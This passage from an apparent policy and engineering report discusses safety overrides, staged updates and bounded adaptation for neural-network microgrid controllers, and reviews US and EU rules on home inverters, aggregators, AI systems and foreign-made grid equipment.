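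4. Droop control brings the voltage back towards its target. Meanwhile, a training program gives the rejected command a large penalty and retrains the network.
5. The network regains control once h is large enough to stay positive for several more periods at its present rate of change.

To test the trigger, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The target was 480 volts and the limit was 494.4 volts. On average, the module switched to droop control at 492.1 volts, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit. In normal runs with only the solar inverter, the override never triggered. The neural network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds in these runs, compared with 102 milliseconds for droop control.

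Returning control to the neural network is fairly recent. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the original Simplex design stayed in charge indefinitely after a switch. That paper added the switch back and the retraining. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove in advance that the backup is safe by using checks during operation. This could allow a more capable backup than droop control, though the paper's examples were robots and aircraft.

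The retrained network does not need a separate test because the design's safety depends on the decision module and droop control. Both rely on a mathematical model of the microgrid. Damare and colleagues compared that model with a detailed real-time simulator, and the voltages differed by at most 0.21 percent. They needed a separate certificate for each of three configurations, which had up to three power sources, and the battery could not switch from discharging to charging during a run.

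The neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator. A round trip between them took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period, so each command arrived one period late. A test that ran everything inside one program would not have revealed this delay.

### What can go wrong with an override

An override that triggers too early usually only reduces performance. The solar inverter, for example, took 102 milliseconds to settle instead of 68. The loss would be greater if the learned controller were saving battery charge for the night and the backup rule had no forecast. Attackers could also trigger the override early on purpose.

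Poorly chosen thresholds could make control pass back and forth between the two controllers many times a second, so the return rule requires a larger margin than the trigger. A longer wait before switching back also makes this rapid switching less likely, but it keeps the slower controller in use for longer.

A false measurement can defeat the safeguard. If the decision module's sensor reads 3 percent low, it will show 492.1 volts when the real voltage is about 507, well past the limit. Droop control, the backup, might use the same sensor and so get the same wrong reading. When Damare and colleagues altered the neural network's inputs, the module switched in time, but it can do this only if its own data are correct. A second sensor and a simple overvoltage relay, neither of which the controller can change, would protect against this fault.

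Many sites may also fall back to droop control at once. Suppose 10,000 home batteries are each discharging at 5 kW on a learned schedule when a voltage dip triggers every override. If the grid is near its normal frequency, droop control might cut their output almost to zero. The grid would then suddenly lose about 50 MW, even though every safeguard worked as designed.

To avoid this, droop control can start from the battery's present output. The inverter shifts its droop line so that it still delivers 5 kW at the present frequency, then removes the shift over several minutes. The inverter responds to frequency throughout, so removing the shift gradually doesn't delay its help in an emergency. Varying the trigger settings between sites would also help, as it did with Germany's solar panels. Operators also need a count of overrides across the whole fleet, because overrides that are routine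 individually can disturb the grid when thousands happen in the same second.

### Staged updates and lost connections

A manufacturer can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few sites first. Suppose it updates 100 of 10,000 microgrids, waits a month, and sees 200 islandings, all successful. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent. That result is still consistent with up to about 150 failures in a storm that islands all 10,000 sites. Staging catches common faults, such as an update that breaks one site in ten, but misses faults that appear only in rare weather.

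The new controller can also run in shadow mode first, where it calculates commands without sending them. This reveals impossible or erratic commands at no risk to customers, but it cannot show how the grid or neighbouring controllers would respond to the commands.

To roll back an update, a device must already have the old version stored, because the site may have no internet connection during the outage that exposes the fault. The device should be able to return to the old version automatically, for example after three overrides in an hour, although this won't recharge a battery that the new controller has drained. The old version may also have security flaws that the update fixed, so the manufacturer has to decide which earlier versions are still acceptable.

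Droop control continues when communication fails, but each inverter needs a rule for what to do with the last correction it received. In the two-inverter island, both droop lines are 0.1 Hz higher than normal to bring the frequency to 50 Hz. If both inverters keep that shift when the link fails, they still share the load correctly. If the small one resets its shift to zero and the large one doesn't, they supply about 27 and 63 kW instead of 30 and 60. Keeping the last value is a sensible default, provided it was within limits, and the inverters can remove it slowly if the link stays down.

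### Freezing a controller, or limiting what it can learn

A frozen controller keeps the same parameters until somebody deliberately replaces them. Tests and proofs about it therefore stay valid for longer, and after a failure, investigators can reproduce what it did. But the microgrid still changes as batteries lose capacity and neighbours install new equipment, so the tests and proofs gradually stop matching it.

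A controller that adapts inside a proved range can follow such changes. The line with six inverters, for example, is stable when all the gains add up to less than 20. A utility that expects at most ten inverters could let each one learn any gain below 2, and no combination of those gains would destabilise the line. This limit weakens control when few inverters are present. A single one would leave a voltage error of 4.5 percent instead of 4.2. Adding an eleventh inverter would require new limits for all of them.

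A proof of stability doesn't guarantee good performance. Stability conditions don't cover stored energy, so a controller could stay within its stable range and still learn to leave the battery empty before a storm. Poisoned training data could also teach it to do this. Adaptive controllers therefore need a fixed minimum battery charge for outages and a record of each change to their parameters.

Whether to freeze a controller or let it adapt within limits probably depends on how fast it acts. Nobody would have time to notice that a controller managing an island's frequency had learned something harmful, so frozen or conventional rules make more sense there until researchers have tested bounded adaptation on real microgrids. A battery schedule changes over minutes or hours, so an operator can let it adapt within limits on charge and power. Many owners could do without continuous learning by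 collecting data for a season, retraining offline, repeating the checks, and installing the new version in stages before the next storm season.

The proved range depends on a model that can become outdated. In the microgrid simulated by Saccani and colleagues, the model error could grow to about 120 times its estimated value before the stability condition failed. Other microgrids may tolerate a much smaller increase. Operators can compare the model's predictions with measurements, stop the learning when the errors approach the assumed bound, and leave the conventional controllers running while an engineer updates the model.

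## Laws and standards for small devices and learned controllers

Limits on what a controller may learn are useful only if someone is required to set them, check them and answer for the result. Technical standards describe how equipment should behave, but they are binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. Laws mostly apply to companies above a certain size, or to products when they go on sale. This approach works poorly for a home inverter, worse for an aggregator that controls 600,000 of them, and perhaps worst for a microgrid controller that retrains on site.

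### A 5 kW home inverter

In the United States, the local utility decides whether an inverter may connect, usually under IEEE 1547, the 2018 standard for connecting distributed energy resources. The standard specifies electrical behaviour in detail, such as requiring an inverter to stay connected for nearly five minutes at frequencies as low as 57 Hz, the level at which some Californian solar plants tripped almost instantly in 2016. An independent laboratory tests a sample of each model under the product standard UL 1741, and the certificate covers every later unit, but nobody tests a street full of inverters together.

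Security gets much less attention. IEEE 1547 requires a communication port but leaves others to decide how to secure it. IEEE 1547.3, published in 2023, gives advice on topics such as access rights and encryption, but it is a guide, so manufacturers have to follow it only where a utility or regulator writes it into its rules. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have a unique password or make the user choose one. No federal law requires this of all home devices.

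A manufacturer can usually update an inverter's software without approval, provided the functions the laboratory certified stay the same. Households have no duty to report failures. The manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could seriously injure someone, such as a fire risk, but a weak password would rarely qualify.

The European Union puts more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. Its rules for connecting generators to the grid start at 800 watts, so they cover home inverters. Since August 2025, the Radio Equipment Directive has also set basic security requirements for radio devices that can connect to the internet. Manufacturers may assess their own devices against a common standard, but an independent body must assess any device that users can run without a password.

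The Cyber Resilience Act goes further, covering nearly all products that contain software and any cloud service from the manufacturer that they need to work. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must ship devices with secure default settings and provide free security updates for as long as the devices can be expected to be in use, normally at least five years. An ordinary inverter seems to fall into the act's default category, in which the manufacturer assesses compliance itself. The manufacturer must repeat the assessment if an update changes the product's purpose or weakens its compliance, but no authority approves updates in advance.

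One of the act's duties has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, even in products they sold years ago. They do not have to report a flaw that only a researcher has found, so most of the flaws DIVD has counted in home energy devices would probably not have triggered a report.

### An aggregator with 600,000 inverters

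NERC's mandatory standards for the North American grid generally apply to power plants above 75 MVA (roughly 75 MW) that connect at 100 kV or more. NERC also had until May 2026 to register the owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more, though fewer standards apply to these plants.

A 5 kW inverter is 4,000 times too small to be covered, even when one company controls many of them. A company that ran thirty 100 MW solar farms, 3 GW in total, from a single control room would have to restrict access to the room, authorise and document software changes, and report a serious security incident within an hour, because the room controls more than 1,500 MW. A company that controlled 600,000 home inverters, also 3 GW in total, would have none of these duties.

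NERC cannot simply lower the threshold, because the federal law behind its standards excludes local distribution, which the states regulate. The national association of state regulators published security baselines for distribution grids and small energy devices in 2024, but each state decides whether to use them. An aggregator that sells into a wholesale market must also pass the market operator's tests, which check whether its fleet delivers the promised power but reveal little about who else could control it.

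The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lists aggregators among the companies it covers. Member states had to put it into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. It requires companies in listed sectors to manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and makes senior managers responsible. But it generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. An aggregator with 40 employees that earns €10 a year from each of 600,000 inverters has a turnover of €6 million, so it could control 3 GW and still be exempt. A government can override the exemption if a company's failure would seriously affect public safety, but it must first identify the company.

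The electricity cybersecurity code, an EU regulation in force since June 2024, has a better test, an index that national authorities use to measure how much a company's failure could disrupt the grid. A small company with a large fleet of devices can therefore be covered. The code's duties take effect in stages over several years, and it is too early to tell how many aggregators the authorities will include.

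European grid operators also test aggregators that sell fast frequency reserves. The operator must check that an aggregator's fleet responds correctly before the fleet can take part, and again at least every five years or when the equipment changes. An aggregator that only shifts charging to cheaper hours may never be tested this way.

### A microgrid controller that retrains on site

IEEE 2030.7 is the standard for microgrid controllers. Its companion, IEEE 2030.8 (2018), sets out how to test a controller's dispatch and transitions in simulation, with hardware in the loop or on site. Both standards describe a controller's behaviour but leave the method open, so a neural network can pass the same tests as a set of written rules. The owner or the utility normally decides in the contract whether to require the tests.

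Neither standard settles what happens after the controller retrains. Utilities' connection agreements typically require permission for changes that could affect the grid. That clearly includes adding a battery, but it might not include retraining that slightly changes ten thousand parameters in a neural network. An owner who retrains every week has an obvious reason to assume it doesn't, since they would otherwise need permission each time.

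The most direct official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued it on 3 December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. They want operators to understand an AI system before installing it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way to fall back to safe operation. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limit on how much a model may drift before operators have to retest it.

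A US microgrid owner will seldom have to report a failure to an energy regulator. Utilities must tell the Energy Department about an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW for 15 minutes, or an outage that affects more than 50,000 customers for an hour. It would take 1,500 microgrids with a load of 200 kW each to reach 300 MW.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of electricity. The developer must then manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and do its own assessment of the system, without an outside certifier. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December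 2027. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Which microgrid controllers will count as high-risk is uncertain. The act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. But its introductory notes describe safety components as protecting infrastructure without being needed to run it, and give a water-pressure monitor as an example. On that reading, an AI system that watches a battery for overheating is high-risk, while a neural network that runs the battery all day may not be, even though its failure could black out a clinic.

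The EU laws also set different deadlines for reporting a failure:

| EU law | Who reports | Trigger | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | manufacturer | exploited flaw or severe security incident | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | medium or large company in a listed sector | significant incident | 24 hours |
| Electricity cybersecurity code | company with a high impact on the grid | serious cyberattack | 4 hours |
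| AI Act (from December 2027) | developer of a high-risk system | serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Most of these triggers require an attack or a large disruption. If a retrained controller empties a small site's battery before a storm, quite possibly nobody has to report it, and other owners of the same controller would not hear of the problem.

### American limits on foreign equipment

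On 28 July 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Its notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), cites the risk that foreign firms could switch inverters off remotely or use them to collect data. New foreign-made models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Older models can stay on the market, but any new variant needs fresh authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). The law firm adds that the rule names no country but is widely understood to target China.

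On 20 August, the FCC (2026) revised the list to cover only inverters that can run in parallel with the grid and have, or can accept, a wired or wireless remote connection. The revision sets no minimum size, so the list includes the 5 kW inverter that NERC's standards miss. Inverters that cannot connect to the grid are exempt because their failures stay local. US-made inverters with more than 65 percent domestic content by cost are also exempt, as are models that qualify for a federal manufacturing tax credit. Manufacturers can also apply for individual approval. The content and tax exemptions have little to do with how well an inverter resists attack, and a US-made inverter with an easily guessed factory password could qualify for both.

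The listing would also have blocked software updates for foreign inverters that the FCC had already authorised. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) therefore allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and updates that keep a device working. It is less clear whether they include a retrained controller whose only improvement is earning more from trading electricity. Many inverters now on roofs will still be there in 2029, so the FCC will probably have to extend the waiver or leave them without patches.

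A separate executive order of 26 August 2026, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), covers larger equipment. It lets the Energy Secretary ban the purchase or installation of foreign-made equipment if a supplier is linked to a listed foreign government and the deal poses an undue risk. The order covers equipment such as inverters, batteries and industrial controllers in power stations and substations but excludes local distribution, so it should not reach home inverters or most microgrids. The Secretary may also set conditions on updating installed equipment, or order its removal after considering the effect on reliability.

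As of early December, utilities do not know exactly what the order will prohibit. The law firm McGuireWoods expects the final rules around 24 December. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive thinks the order could permanently shut Chinese battery and inverter makers out of the US market and affect projects that began construction before 2026.

### European limits, and whether the country matters

The EU has so far restricted funding for some inverters, but not their sale. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that guidance adopted in April 2026 bars EU-funded projects from using solar and battery inverters from suppliers the European Commission considers high-risk. Huawei is one of these suppliers, according to Clark and Martuscelli's *Commission blocks EU funding for Huawei solar tech* (2026). The guidance does not affect households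 that pay for their own panels. National governments can still buy such inverters with their own money, and installed ones can keep running, according to DW.

The European Commission's draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act, published in January 2026, is a stronger measure but still a proposal. It would let the Commission identify security risks and require countermeasures in 18 sectors, including energy. TechRepublic's *EU's New Cybersecurity Act Could Ban High-Risk Suppliers* reports that these could include phasing out products already in use. However, PV Tech's *EU's revised cybersecurity law targets 'high risk' suppliers* reports that the Commission's press statement mentioned mandatory removal of risky suppliers only for telecoms.

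The best argument for restricting suppliers by country is that no test of a device can rule out a malicious update later. A government that can give orders to a manufacturer could make it send one, however secure the device was when it left the factory. The risk is greater when a few suppliers control much of the capacity. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (Groothuis, 2025), a question to the Commission from a Dutch member of the European Parliament, puts the capacity controlled by six Chinese suppliers at over 219 GW. Security rules that treat all suppliers alike would do little to reduce that concentration.

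But a ban does not fix default passwords, which attackers have used, or the flaws that researchers have found in European inverters. It also leaves in place equipment that is already installed. Industry groups told Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, that limits should depend on what equipment can do and that limits based on geography threaten investment. These groups have money at stake, but Touriño Jacobo (2026) also reports, in *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, that American factories cannot yet meet domestic demand. If the shortage delays batteries and microgrids, some clinics will not have them during the next hurricane.

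A narrower approach is to restrict remote control without replacing the hardware. SolarPower Europe's *European Commission publishes draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act* (2026) calls for mandatory security controls across the industry and limits on controlling European solar systems from outside the EU. This is practical at large plants. An expert quoted by PV Tech argues that a strong firewall and regular inspection can compensate for an untrusted inverter, and expects the Commission to avoid forced replacement if it can. CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* advises developers to prepare evidence for lenders, such as records of remote access and secure updates.

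Homes are harder to protect because households will not inspect their inverters' traffic. A company that the manufacturer does not own could run the control server in Europe and check updates before sending them. This would cost more and give attackers another server to target, but households could keep inverters that already work. A sensible policy would probably start with the same security rules for every supplier and add limits on remote control where a foreign government has power over the manufacturer. Hardware bans make most sense for equipment whose updates no independent party can check.

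### Counting what one party can command

Size thresholds can miss fleets of small devices, as their critics argue. Lithuania, for example, has barred suppliers from countries it considers a threat from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW. Twenty-one home inverters together exceed that limit, but the law applies it to each installation separately, so a fleet of small installations can escape it whatever their total capacity.

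Thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that the cost of compliance falls hardest on small firms. Suppose that security staff and a yearly audit cost an aggregator €600,000. An aggregator with 600,000 inverters would pay €1 per inverter, while a start-up with 3,000 would pay €200, possibly more than it earns from each one, and might close or never open. Applying power-station rules to every household would be an even heavier burden.

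This argument supports keeping a threshold but gives little reason to measure it per device. A regulator could instead add up the capacity that one party can command or update. With a threshold of 100 MW, the duty would begin at 20,000 home inverters, which would exempt the start-up and cover the 3 GW fleet. The regulator would also have to count software companies, because ten aggregators with 50 MW each may all use one cloud platform, and an attacker could reach all ten by breaking into it. Deciding who "can command" an inverter is harder than checking its rated capacity, since the manufacturer, the aggregator and the installer may all have access. A register of that access would help regulators but could also help attackers, so it should be confidential.

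### Certifying limits instead of versions

A certificate covers the version that a laboratory tested, so if a controller is retrained weekly, its certificate could be out of date before it is issued. Requiring approval for every version would stop frequent retraining. It could also delay urgent security patches, which is a good reason to let manufacturers update ordinary inverters without prior approval.

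The AI Act makes some allowance for systems that keep learning. The developer of a high-risk system can describe the permitted changes as part of the first assessment. Only a substantial change outside that description then requires a new assessment. US medical device regulators use a similar arrangement. A microgrid developer could specify the largest droop shift the controller may learn, the minimum battery charge it must keep, and the tests each new version must pass before it takes over. A hospital that retrained the controller beyond those limits could take on the developer's legal duties.

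This suits controllers with proved limits much better than ones whose developers can only report good test results. It also depends on conditions outside the developer's control, such as whether a neighbour adds another inverter to the line. The certificate should therefore state the conditions under which it lapses, such as exceeding a maximum number of inverters on the line. The utility is the obvious party to check that number because it approves each new connection, but to do so it must know which controllers on the line are learning.
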